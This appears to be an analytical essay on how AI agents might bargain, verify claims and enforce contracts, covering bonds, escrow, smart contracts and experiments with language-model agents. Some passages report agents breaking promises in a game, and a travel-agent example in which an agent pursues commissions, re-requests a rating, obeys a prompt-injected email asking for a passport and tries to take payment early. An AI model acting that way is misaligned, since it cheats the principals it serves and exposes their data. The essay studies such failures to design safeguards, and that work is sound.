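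Paying people to be honest would cost too much. If the buyer paid only the seller's stated cost and the seller received the buyer's full stated value, neither could change their own price by misreporting, so neither would have a reason to lie. But somebody would have to cover the difference between the two prices, which is the entire gain from the trade.

The theorem doesn't apply when everybody knows that the buyer's value is above the seller's cost. The two can then agree on any price in between. Strangers often don't know this.

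### What happens when people talk first

*(In)efficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) reports that people who bargain without talking usually do about as well as the theory predicts. People who talk first do better. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003), some pairs talked in person, some wrote to each other, and the rest could not communicate. Pairs who could communicate achieved 98% of the possible gains. That figure includes the pairs who wrote, which is encouraging for agents, although an earlier experiment by Valley and colleagues found that talking helped most in person.

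Text also helped in a real market. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting people attach a short message to a price offer, but only on the desktop version. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* compares desktop and mobile users before and after the change, and estimates that messages reduced failed negotiations by 14% among people who sent them because the option became available. The effect grew as people learned what to write.

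McGinn and colleagues attribute their result to reciprocal disclosure, in which one person reveals something true about what the item is worth to them and the other responds in kind. Whether people do this depends heavily on how they have treated each other. In *Trust and truth* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2006), anonymous pairs played a prisoner's dilemma and then bargained over an item. When both had cooperated, 64% revealed their value honestly and 7% lied outright. Among cooperators whose partner had defected, only 6% were honest and 53% lied. Talking substantially improved bargaining when both had cooperated, but made no significant difference when one had defected.

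Conscience can also discourage people from lying. *The aversion to lying* (Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which sellers wrote to buyers about their own skill. Sellers disliked lying more when the lie was bigger, and they lied least when they could choose their own words.

Honest agents might complete more deals without making their counterparties any more honest. In the model in Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, a small share of people always tell the truth, and everyone else exaggerates less when they talk because they don't want to lose a deal with one of these people. Possajennikov and Saran later tested a version without talking, in which some participants faced a computer that always named its true value. The human players exaggerated as much as before. More of the worthwhile trades went through in some settings, but only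 because the computer never held out for a better price.

Agents could limit the risk of sharing private information by taking turns. *Quid pro quo*, by Blume and Park, shows that even rivals can exchange information if each reveals a little at a time and can stop when the other does. Fifty rounds would be tedious for people, but agents could finish them in seconds. The method works best with facts that each side can check, since otherwise both could lie in every round.

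### Proving a fact without showing the details

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. Suppose the seller wants to know that the buyer has 100 euros before reserving the item. The proof could work roughly like this:

1. **The bank signs a statement.** It contains the buyer's balance of 8,420 euros, the date, and the public key of the buyer's agent.
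2. **The agent makes the proof.** The proof shows that the agent holds a statement with the bank's signature, today's date and the agent's own key, and that the balance is at least 100 euros.
3. **The seller checks it.** The seller's software uses the bank's public key. It learns that the buyer has enough money, but never sees the 8,420.

The seller now has to trust the bank instead of the buyer's word. The proof also covers only the buyer's balance at the moment the bank signed. The buyer could spend the money an hour later, or show the same balance to other sellers, much as an agent can reuse a mandate.

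Repeated proofs can still reveal the secret. If the seller can ask whether the balance is above 5,000 euros, then above 7,500, and so on, ten answers are enough to narrow any balance up to 10,000 euros to a range of 10 euros. The buyer's agent should therefore answer only the question the deal requires.

A proof also covers only what somebody thought to ask. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds while using very little gasoline, and pays for what turns out to be an elephant. Asking more questions helps, but each answer reveals more about the item, and sometimes a single answer reveals too much. During the Second World War, for example, proof that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped a rival program even without any details of the method.

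### Bargaining inside a sealed program

Both sides could put their secrets into a program that reveals only the result, instead of proving facts one at a time. They could run the program on protected hardware or use secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate the result together without any of them holding all the information.

The result can reveal a secret. Suppose the program compares the two limits and, if a deal is possible, sets the price at the midpoint. If the buyer's limit is 140 euros and the seller's is 80, the price is 110, and the buyer can use it to calculate the seller's limit. To prevent this, the two sides could choose a price beforehand and have the program announce only whether both accept it. If both accept 100 euros, the buyer learns only that the seller's limit is 100 or less.

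Sealing the program doesn't give anyone a reason to enter their true limit. If the buyer enters 140, a seller who enters 110 instead of 80 gets 125 euros instead of 110. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers this case because it includes rules under which both sides report in confidence to a neutral coordinator. A sealed program can ease the fear of disclosure, but if both sides report strategically, they still can't get more than 84% of the possible gain in the standard example.

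Attestation could help a little by showing that each agent has instructions to enter its principal's real limit. But the agent relies on what its principal tells it, so a seller who wants to exaggerate can give an honest agent a false limit.

*Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure* (Bires, 2025) describes a more flexible version for language models. Each principal gives confidential information to their own model. The two models discuss everything, then pass back only a limited part. This would suit a negotiation that depends on more than a number, such as a job offer to someone with a medical condition. It could also limit the damage if one agent tricks the other into revealing a secret, because the secret would stay between the two models. However, the agent that learned it could still use it to get a better price.

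### Selling an idea without giving it away

An idea is especially hard to sell because the buyer wants to examine it first, and after examining it no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of John Harrison, an English clockmaker who worked out how to measure longitude at sea. After he revealed his clock, officials kept changing the conditions for the prize, and it took about forty years and the king's help for him to get his reward.

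Suppose an invention is worth 100,000 euros with an investor's help and 40,000 without it. If the inventor explains it, the investor can take the idea and pay nothing. The inventor therefore keeps quiet and earns 40,000, and the investor earns nothing. Stephenson and colleagues propose that the two send agents into protected hardware instead:

1. **The principals set limits.** The investor gives an agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives an agent the idea.
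2. **The agents talk openly.** The inventor's agent explains everything, and the investor's agent evaluates it.
3. **Each agent accepts or leaves.** The investor's agent offers a price, which the inventor's agent can refuse.
4. **The program releases or deletes.** If both accept, the investor gets the idea and the inventor gets the money. Otherwise, the program deletes the idea and the whole conversation.

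In the model, the agents split the extra 60,000 euros equally, so the investor pays the inventor 70,000 for an idea worth 100,000. Both do better than if they had stayed silent. People who meet in person can't copy the last step, because an investor can't forget an idea on request.

The two limits also protect against mistakes. The inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low, and the budget caps how much the investor's agent can overpay. In one of the paper's examples, this cap meant payment errors could be 50% larger before the investor would have done better to stay out.

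The hardware still has to keep the secret. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing it among several operators, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If the chance of catching any one of them is *p*, and each would pay a penalty *C* when caught, the most valuable secret the arrangement can protect is worth

*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 100,000 euros, one operator can safely hold a secret worth up to 100,000 euros. If three operators would have to collude, the limit rises to 2.1 million euros. But an attack that left no trace would bring the chance of detection close to zero, and the limit with it. Known attacks on protected hardware make this a serious concern for valuable secrets. An inventor could still reveal only part of an idea, as long as that part is worth less than the limit.

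Deletion also can't hide whether the agents made a deal. An investor could tell an agent to leave unless the invention used a particular chemical. If the agent left, the investor would learn something about the invention without paying. Charging a fee for each attempt, or allowing only one, would make this harder.

### Would the agents talk?

The scheme helps only if agents reveal more when it is safer to do so. Bottazzi and Park tested this with ten language models in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026). Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions, and another model scored how much of the invention each agent revealed, from 0 to 1. None of the models ran on protected hardware. The researchers varied only the claims in the prompt and the result of a simulated attestation check.

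| Evidence the agent received | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| **A statement that there is no protection** | 0.303 |
| **A statement that there is protection** | 0.445 |
| **The same statement, and a check that passes** | 0.468 |
| **The same statement, and a check that fails** | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check. A passed check had little effect on average because it raised disclosure in some models and lowered it in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.569 to 0.163. The agents also trusted unproven claims too readily. A sentence claiming protection raised disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest investor could learn more just by adding that sentence.

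Newer models may judge such evidence better, but a principal doesn't have to rely on the model's judgment. Ordinary software could check the attestation first and give the agent the secret only if the check passes. This would prevent the dangerous mistake of revealing the secret in an unprotected place, though an overcautious agent might still withhold it in a safe one. Bottazzi and Park describe an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, in which language models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under the sealed arrangement.

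### What nobody can certify

A bank can certify a balance and a supplier can certify an invoice, but nobody can certify what an item is worth to the person who wants it. A buyer with 8,420 euros in the bank may value the item at only 110. The buyer's agent could prove that its mandate allows no more than 120 euros, but the buyer chose that limit and may have set it low on purpose.

Other facts can narrow the range. If another seller has signed an offer to supply the same item for 105 euros, the buyer has little reason to pay more than that. An invoice could also show what a seller paid for the goods. But each side will choose the evidence that helps it, so a seller with three invoices will show the highest.

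Buyers have good reason to be careful about what they reveal. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Consumers' total gains from buying fell by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers got a lower price.

Xie then models a seller's agent that estimates how much the buyer values an item, and a buyer's agent that makes its own estimate. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of the value, and the buyer insists on a share *σ*. If the seller's agent estimates the value at *S* and the buyer's agent at *B*, they can trade only if

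(1 − *η*)*S* ≤ (1 − *σ*)*B*.

Suppose both sides agree that the buyer should keep 20% of what the item is worth to them. The seller's agent estimates that value at 150 euros and asks for 120. The buyer's agent estimates it at 130 and will pay at most 104. The deal fails even though the item costs only 80 euros to deliver. Proof that the seller's agent followed the agreed rule wouldn't help, because the agents disagree only about the item's value.

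Verification can restore trade only if it settles the actual disagreement:

| Why the deal fails | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|
| **The seller offers 10% of the value and the buyer wants 20%** | None, because one side has to change its terms |
| **The agents disagree about the value** | Proof of what the seller's data indicate, in some cases |
| **The buyer suspects the seller's agent of breaking its own pricing rule** | Proof of which program set the price |

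Evidence from the seller can also lead the buyer to pay more. In one of Xie's examples, converted here into euros, an item is worth either 50 or 150 euros to the buyer, with equal probability. The buyer's agent has information that is right 72% of the time, and it points to the lower value. The agent estimates the value at 78 euros and, if it must keep 20% of that for the buyer, will pay up to 62.40 euros. The seller then proves that its own data, which are right 78% of the time, point to the higher value. The buyer's agent raises its estimate to 108 euros and its limit to 86.40 euros.

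If the item costs the seller 70 euros, this proof allows a deal that would otherwise have failed. If it costs 40 euros, the two could have traded anyway, and the proof lets the seller charge up to 24 euros more. The proof also shows only what the seller's data indicate, and the data may be wrong about what the item is worth to the buyer.

Proof that a seller follows a restrained pricing rule can benefit both sides. In another of Xie's examples, a buyer who can't verify the rule insists on at least 25% of the value, and the seller's agent charges whatever earns the most. With verification, the seller chooses the restrained rule, the buyer accepts a minimum of 5%, and the seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. However, the buyer is nearly indifferent between the two minimums, so a small change in the assumptions could reverse the choice. Nobody has yet tested the model with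 real agents.

Sellers may not provide the proofs that buyers need most. Xie points out that a seller bears the cost of verification but doesn't receive all the benefit when buyers no longer have to investigate for themselves. The seller does benefit from a proof that justifies a higher price, so it may pay for that proof even when doing so adds nothing to the total gain to buyer and seller.

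## Can a contract between agents enforce itself?

Even after agreeing on a price, a seller may profit from not shipping. In the pay-first example, a seller who has the goods gains 80 euros more by keeping the buyer's 100 euros without delivering than by delivering. A lawsuit over 100 euros is rarely worthwhile, but the two sides can set money aside before the deal so that cheating is no longer profitable. The seller can post a bond, a deposit that is lost if the seller cheats. Alternatively, a third party or a program can hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. Both methods require someone to decide whether the seller delivered, and that decision will sometimes be wrong.

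### How large must a bond be?

If every cheat lost the bond, a little over 80 euros would be enough. Suppose instead that cheating comes to light with probability *q*. A seller who posts a bond of *B* euros and then cheats expects to gain 100 − *qB*, compared with 20 for delivering. Honesty therefore pays at least as well if

*B* ≥ 80/*q*.

The bond has to be 100 euros when *q* is 0.8, and 800 euros when *q* is 0.1. Deterring a swindler with nothing to ship requires a larger bond of 100/*q* euros, or 125 euros when *q* is 0.8, because the swindler has no honest profit to give up.

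A larger bond can make up for fewer checks. Suppose a cheat sends a worthless copy that only a 30-euro inspection can tell from the real item. Inspecting one sale in ten costs an average of 3 euros per sale, and tying up an 800-euro bond for two weeks costs about 1.50 euros at 5% annual interest. The total is about 4.50 euros per sale, compared with 30 euros if every sale is inspected. But requiring the bond shuts out honest sellers who don't have 800 euros to spare.

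Honest sellers may also lose their bonds by mistake, with probability *f*. The bond then has to be at least 80/(*q* − *f*), and the honest seller's expected loss, *fB*, must not exceed the 20-euro profit. Both conditions can hold only if *f* is at most one fifth of *q*. When *q* is 0.8 and *f* is 5%, the bond has to be about 107 euros, and mistakes cost an honest seller an average of 5.33 euros per sale, more than a quarter of the profit. Paying forfeited bonds to buyers would compensate those who lost money, but it would give other buyers a reason to make false complaints.

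A bond sized for one sale can't protect many sales at once. A seller with a 100-euro bond who takes 1,000 orders gains 80,000 euros by cheating on all of them and loses only 100. The bond has to grow with the number of unfinished orders, so somebody has to count them.

### How accurate must an escrow judge be?

Let *r* be the chance that the judge wrongly refuses to pay an honest seller, and *w* the chance that the judge wrongly pays a cheat. An honest seller spends 80 euros on delivery, while a cheat spends nothing. Delivery pays at least as well as cheating if

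100(1 − *r*) − 80 ≥ 100*w*,

which simplifies to *r* + *w* ≤ 0.2.

This is a demanding standard. A judge who is right about 85% of honest sellers and 85% of cheats fails it, because the two error rates add up to 30%. A judge who ignores the evidence and pays everyone, refuses everyone or tosses a coin has a total of 100%. The buyers in the card experiment followed 62% of true recommendations and 50% of false ones, so as escrow judges their error rates would have added up to 88%.

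The limit of 0.2 is the seller's profit as a share of the price. If competition pushes the price down to 85 euros, the profit is 5 euros and the two error rates can add up to at most about 0.06. Agents that bargain hard over price therefore need a more accurate judge.

Adding judges can help. If three judges each err 15% of the time, independently, a majority errs about 6% of the time, and the total falls from 30% to 12%. But Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of systems through which agents hire and pay one another, that evaluators with the same model, prompt or sources can fail together. They also warn that a seller's wording may sway an AI evaluator even when the facts are the same.

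Escrow alone doesn't keep out a swindler with no goods, who loses nothing by trying. If the judge wrongly pays 10% of cheats, each attempt earns the swindler 10 euros on average. A bond of just over 11 euros, which the seller forfeits whenever the judge refuses payment, would remove that profit. A larger bond lets the judge make more mistakes in total, but fewer at the expense of honest sellers:

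| Arrangement | Highest *r* + *w* at which delivery pays | Highest *r* that honest sellers can afford |
|---|---|---|
| **Escrow only** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Escrow and a 100-euro bond** | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| **Escrow and a 300-euro bond** | 0.80 | 0.05 |

### Making both sides bet on the verdict

A buyer can cheat too, by receiving the item and claiming that it never came. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, proposes an escrow that deals with both kinds of cheating and calls on an arbiter only when the two sides disagree. With a stake of 100 euros, it would work like this:

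1. **The buyer pays into escrow.** The seller gets the money unless the buyer disputes the delivery in time.
2. **A buyer who disputes it stakes 100 euros.** The seller can give up, in which case the buyer gets back both the payment and the stake.
3. **A seller who wants to contest the claim also stakes 100 euros.** The arbiter then decides.
4. **The winner takes the payment and gets their own stake back.** The loser's stake pays the arbiter.

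Suppose the arbiter is wrong 30% of the time. A cheating seller who contests the claim has a 30% chance of gaining 100 euros and a 70% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 40, so giving up is better. An honest seller has the opposite odds, so contesting a false claim is worthwhile. A buyer who has the item and lies about it can therefore expect the seller to contest. The buyer keeps the item, worth 140 euros, but has a 70% chance of losing both the payment and the stake, so lying gains nothing on average, compared with 40 euros for accepting the delivery.

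Schwartzbach proved that a suitable stake exists whenever the arbiter errs less than half the time. This standard is much easier to meet than *r* + *w* ≤ 0.2, which an arbiter with a 30% error rate would fail badly. It can be looser because the stakes discourage cheats from going to the arbiter at all.

The result assumes that both sides calculate this way, have a realistic idea of the arbiter's error rate, and can find another 100 euros. A seller with a convincing forged delivery record might contest the claim and win. A seller who doesn't answer a dispute loses it, so an honest seller could lose the money because an agent was offline.

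*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents that hire other agents. The worker posts a bond, the client can challenge the work by posting a matching bond, and a panel of human experts or AI agents settles disputes that software can't. If someone finds an error after the deadline for challenges, the worker keeps the money but its reputation suffers.

### What a smart contract can see

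Whoever holds money in escrow could steal it. Schwartzbach notes that operators of illegal online markets have repeatedly disappeared with their customers' escrow. A smart contract can reduce this risk. This is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules, so no single person can steal it if the code is sound.

But the program has access only to data on the blockchain. It can confirm that the buyer has paid in digital currency, but not that a parcel has arrived. An outside source, called an oracle, has to report that. If the report is false, the program will still pay out.

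Self-enforcing contracts are easier for digital goods, because code can check whether a file is the one the seller promised. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) describes a contract for such goods in which both sides put down deposits and no human judge is involved. If each side acts in its own interest, honest trade is the only stable outcome.

Some contracts for physical goods rely on the buyer to confirm delivery. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) presents one in which each side deposits twice the price. In its pay-first example, the price is 100 euros, so each side deposits 200. All the money stays locked until the buyer confirms that the item has arrived, after which the buyer can withdraw 100 euros and the seller 300.

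A buyer who has the item will want to confirm, because staying silent costs 100 euros. A buyer who has received nothing has the same incentive, since a false confirmation gets the 100 euros back and a refusal gets nothing. A self-interested buyer would therefore confirm, and the cheating seller would collect. The deposits deter cheating only if the seller believes the buyer would sacrifice another 100 euros out of anger, like the briefcase owner in Robert Frank's example who would sue at a loss.

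Another solution is to name a judge in the contract. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for paying agents on Ethereum, calls this judge the evaluator. The client locks up the payment, the provider submits the work, and only the evaluator can then approve or reject it. The evaluator may be a person, another agent, a program or the client itself.

The draft acknowledges that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes. It offers no appeal, and for valuable jobs it recommends relying on the evaluator's reputation or a stake. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client can get the money back even if the provider has submitted the work. A slow evaluator therefore raises *r*, as a biased one does. A client who acts as evaluator can also refuse to pay for good work.

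*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests using an AI judge as the oracle for work that ordinary code can't assess. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that an injured party may have no legal recourse against an automated verifier. Existing oracles, by contrast, usually have a person or company behind them.

Sun and colleagues compared 12 systems and standards for agent commerce. They asked whether each could keep bad work from being accepted, which corresponds roughly to a low *w*, and whether an honest provider could get good work accepted in reasonable time and at reasonable cost, which corresponds to a low *r*. None fully guaranteed either, but under additional assumptions seven offered the first guarantee and four offered the second. In the workflows they tested, payment sometimes did not reflect valid evidence about the work, even though the escrow functioned correctly.

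### Checking every action in advance

Bonds and escrow deal with a breach after it happens, but some breaches can't be undone, such as sending a copy of someone's passport to a thief. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes blocking any action that an agent can't prove is within its contract.

In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The terms are:

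- **Budget.** Spending commitments, including fees, may never exceed 2,000 euros.
- **Passport.** It may go only to the designated consulate.
- **Hotels.** Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- **Payment.** The agency earns a separate 300 euros, held in escrow, once it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the visa has come through. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

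The contract then works as follows:

1. **Both sides sign the terms in a formal language.** No formula can tell whether a hotel is pleasant, so they also appoint an expert. Here it is a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews.
2. **A program called the Airlock takes charge.** It holds the passport and the 300 euros, and runs the agency's agent in isolation. Both sides use remote attestation to confirm that the Airlock is running the agreed software.
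3. **The agent asks to use a tool and supplies a proof.** It can rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport or collect payment. Each tool comes with a description of everything it might do, and the proof must show that every one of those outcomes would respect the terms.
4. **A checker tests the proof.** If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try something else.
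5. **The contract ends.** If the agent proves that it has met the goal, the Airlock releases the 300 euros without asking the family. Otherwise the Airlock refunds the money.

In the example, the agency's agent is not very honest and first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The booking fails because the hotel has no rating. The expert then rates it 5. The agent asks for another rating but gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first one. The agent then gives up on the Belvedere and books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros.

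The remaining bookings can cost up to 1,100 euros, and simple arithmetic can prove that they fit the budget. The agent can divide that sum between the last two nights as it likes. This flexibility is an advantage over a list of permitted actions, which might need a separate limit for every booking.

Next, an email that claims to come from the visa office asks for the passport. The agent believes the email but can't prove that the address belongs to the consulate, so the passport stays where it is. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the prompt injection or the agent's interest in a commission. The agent also tries and fails to collect the 300 euros while the visa is pending. Once the visa arrives, the same request succeeds, and the family can't hold up the payment.

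### What the proof leaves to trust

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the terms hold whatever the agent does, even if it is hostile, and used Lean to check the proofs. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

| What both sides must trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| **The checker** | It accepts a faulty proof |
| **The isolation** | The agent finds another way out, or somebody tampers with the machine |
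| **The tool descriptions** | A booking service charges a fee that its description rules out |
| **The appointed expert** | A hotel words its listing to win a high rating |
| **The wording of the terms** | The terms leave out something that the family wants |

The checker is probably the least worrying part. It can be a small, open program that many people use and examine, and the same one can serve every contract. Tool descriptions are harder to verify because they describe outside companies, which may change their behavior. The contract treats the expert's rating as correct even if the family finds the hotel terrible.

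A contract's wording may be its weakest point. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a travel contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates and destinations to match. In their own example, the published terms don't say where the hotels should be, so a room in a different city each night would satisfy them.

The proposal also covers only one agent under one contract, and its developers have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough or what this would cost. The proofs stop forbidden actions, but they can't make an agent do anything useful. An agent that booked nothing for 30 days would break no rule, and the family would get its 300 euros back but have no holiday.

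The pay-first buyer would have the same problem. An Airlock could hold the 100 euros and release them once the delivery firm recorded that the parcel had arrived. This would protect the buyer from a seller who sends nothing, but not from one who sends a box of bricks, because the delivery record would look the same as if the seller had sent the goods.

### Do agents do better with binding contracts?

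*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether contracts help agents cooperate. Its test, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a board of 16 squares. Moving onto a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color. Each player starts with two green chips for the neutral corners, but one player's other chips are all red and the other's are all blue. A player who reaches the far corner earns 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, while a player who gets stuck earns nothing.

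In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves. For example, Red might offer to pay for one of Blue's moves onto a red square if Blue pays for one of Red's moves onto a blue square. Either player can refuse when the time comes. This resembles paying a seller in advance, because the player who receives help first may then have no reason to return it.

Six language models each played against an identical copy on 80 boards, with instructions to be selfish. Without contracts, they failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, and includes any cases where a player had run out of chips.

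The researchers then let the players negotiate before the game began. In one version, a separate AI judge turned their agreement into a list of squares and payments. Once both players had approved the list, the game made the payments automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move.

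On the boards where neither player could finish without the other, the results were:

| | No contract | Natural-language contract | Programmatic contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games in which both players finished** | 61% | 46% | 79% |
| **Squares the contract paid for, per game** | None | About 2.6 | About 2.6 |
| **Further deals accepted, per game** | Not reported | 0.7 | 1.4 |

A natural-language contract was worse than no contract at all, even though it was no less generous than the other kind. With either kind, players received help with about 1.3 squares each on average, but each needed two. To finish, they usually had to make another deal during the game, and players with natural-language contracts made half as many of these deals.

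The players' written reasoning suggests why. When players with a natural-language contract declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with a programmatic one. Those with a natural-language contract seem to have assumed it already covered what they needed. The list of squares in a programmatic contract may have made it easier to notice what was missing, though the researchers did not test this directly. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does.

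Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation, because Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among 1,155 moves that the judge approved. However, that check covers only wrongful approvals, the equivalent of *w*. It doesn't measure how often the judge refused a move that the agreement covered, the equivalent of *r*.

In a smaller set of games between different models, the programmatic contract helped even the model that had broken its promises. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points to GPT-4.1's 3.2. With a programmatic contract, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5. Qwen's score rose because GPT-4.1 could safely help it more once Qwen was unable to cheat.

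Contracts were less useful to a player who didn't need help. On boards where only one player depended on the other, the programmatic contract raised the dependent player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the other player's. A company with plenty of other customers may likewise see little reason to sign.

These results come from a simple game and from models that newer ones have surpassed. Most models played each board only once with each kind of contract, and both players could see the whole board and each other's chips. The instructions to be selfish probably made broken promises more common, as the instructions to maximize profit seem to have done in ContractSim. Above all, the game could track every move and transfer the chips automatically, so the programmatic contracts were enforced almost perfectly, without the disputes that a lost parcel or a disappointing hotel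 might cause.

### What the parties leave out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every possible situation. Most contracts are incomplete, and people usually cope by talking again when something unexpected happens. A contract that enforces itself may carry out its terms before they can talk.

Suppose an escrow program refunds the buyer unless the delivery firm records the parcel's arrival by midnight on Friday. A strike delays the parcel until Saturday morning. The buyer now has both an item worth 140 euros and the refunded 100 euros, while the honest seller has lost the 80 euros it cost to deliver. Before midnight, the two might easily have agreed on a small discount for the delay, but by Saturday a selfish buyer has no reason to agree to anything.

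A clause about delays would solve this problem, and agents can draft such clauses easily. In ContractSim, though, agents rarely planned for shortfalls unless told to. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using a separate agent to look for strange outcomes that the terms would allow, such as a flight and a hotel in different cities, and show them to both sides before they sign. An agent could check thousands of these cases before a 100-euro sale, which no lawyer would do. It would still miss events that neither it nor the people who trained it had thought of.

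Quality is harder because the parties may know exactly what they want and still be unable to measure it. They can use a substitute, such as a hotel rating of at least 7, but an agent will then aim for that rating rather than for quality. An agency that earns commissions has a reason to find the most profitable hotel that scores exactly 7, even if a much better one would also fit the budget.

One response is to limit automatic contracts to work that a program can verify. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a market in which agents may sell only such work. It would exclude open-ended creative work, exploratory research and strategic planning without well-defined objectives. This would avoid many disputes, but also rule out much of what people might want to hire an agent for.

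A human or AI expert could judge the rest, and the escrow calculation shows when this might work. If a designer charges 100 euros for a logo that costs 50 to make, the profit is half the price, so *r* + *w* can be as high as 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the seller in the pay-first example. High-margin work can therefore tolerate a less reliable judge, which helps because taste is harder to judge than delivery.

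Sometimes the buyer and seller both know the truth but can't prove it to anyone else. If the parcel contains bricks, the seller knows and the buyer soon finds out, but an honest buyer and a lying one could both produce a photograph of bricks in the box. For better evidence, a packing station could film the item going into the box, or a trusted shop could open the parcel in front of the buyer, but either option adds a cost and another party to trust.

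### When people still need a court

Unlike an automatic contract, courts and arbitrators can decide what the two sides would reasonably have meant if they had thought of the strike. They can also question witnesses, examine the bricks, and refuse to enforce a deal that one side obtained by fraud or that harms people who never agreed to it.

A court can also order somebody to pay more than they deposited. If a faulty battery from a 100-euro sale burns down the buyer's house, a 110-euro bond will cover almost none of the damage. The buyer then needs a legally liable person or company with money or insurance. Making every seller deposit enough to replace a house would end most small sales.

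In a dispute over 100 euros, an arbitrator who charged only 50 would use up most of the 60 euros the trade creates. Stakes like Schwartzbach's can help because they discourage weak claims, so the parties rarely have to pay for a decision. A larger supply contract can more easily cover the cost of having a person read the terms, hear both sides and correct an automatic decision.

Whoever rules on a dispute also needs some power over the money. Once a program has paid a seller whom nobody can identify, a ruling in the buyer's favor may be worthless. To prepare for this, the buyer and seller can name an arbitrator in the contract and leave part of the payment in escrow for a few weeks after delivery. The arbitrator can then award that money to the buyer without finding the seller.

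## When does the power to commit make bargaining worse?

A seller can use a bond to commit to a demand as well as to a promise. In the pay-first example, the item is worth 140 euros to the buyer and costs the seller 80 to deliver, so a deal creates 60 euros of gain. Suppose the seller can prove that it will forfeit 100 euros if it accepts less than 139. A self-interested buyer will then pay 139 and gain 1 euro.

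### Winning by tying your own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling described this tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Telling the seller they won't pay more doesn't bind the buyer. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by having fewer options.

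Schelling pointed out that using an agent can make a commitment credible if the agent's instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them. One of his examples is an agent whose board of directors has authorized $16,000 and can't meet again for months. A signed mandate with a limit of 100 euros could work similarly if the buyer can't sign another one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene. A principal who wants to bargain hard therefore has a reason to give up the approval screens that protect against an agent's mistakes.

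Schelling also noted that the seller could get around the bet by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel it, since the third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A smart contract that nobody can alter would prevent this.

### When both sides lock in a demand

Now suppose the buyer and seller each commit to gaining at least 40 euros. The buyer can't pay more than 100 and the seller can't accept less than 120, so they lose the whole 60 euros. Schelling imagined this happening when two people send each other binding offers by letter and the letters cross in the mail.

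Faster messages don't fully solve the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in 60% before either finds out.

In a simple model, the agents agree on 110 euros and gain 30 each if neither locks in a demand. If one locks in a gain of 40, the other accepts the remaining 20. If both lock in that demand, they get nothing. When neither knows what the other will do, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to lock in one third of the time. They then lose one deal in nine and average 26.67 euros each, compared with 30 if neither could commit.

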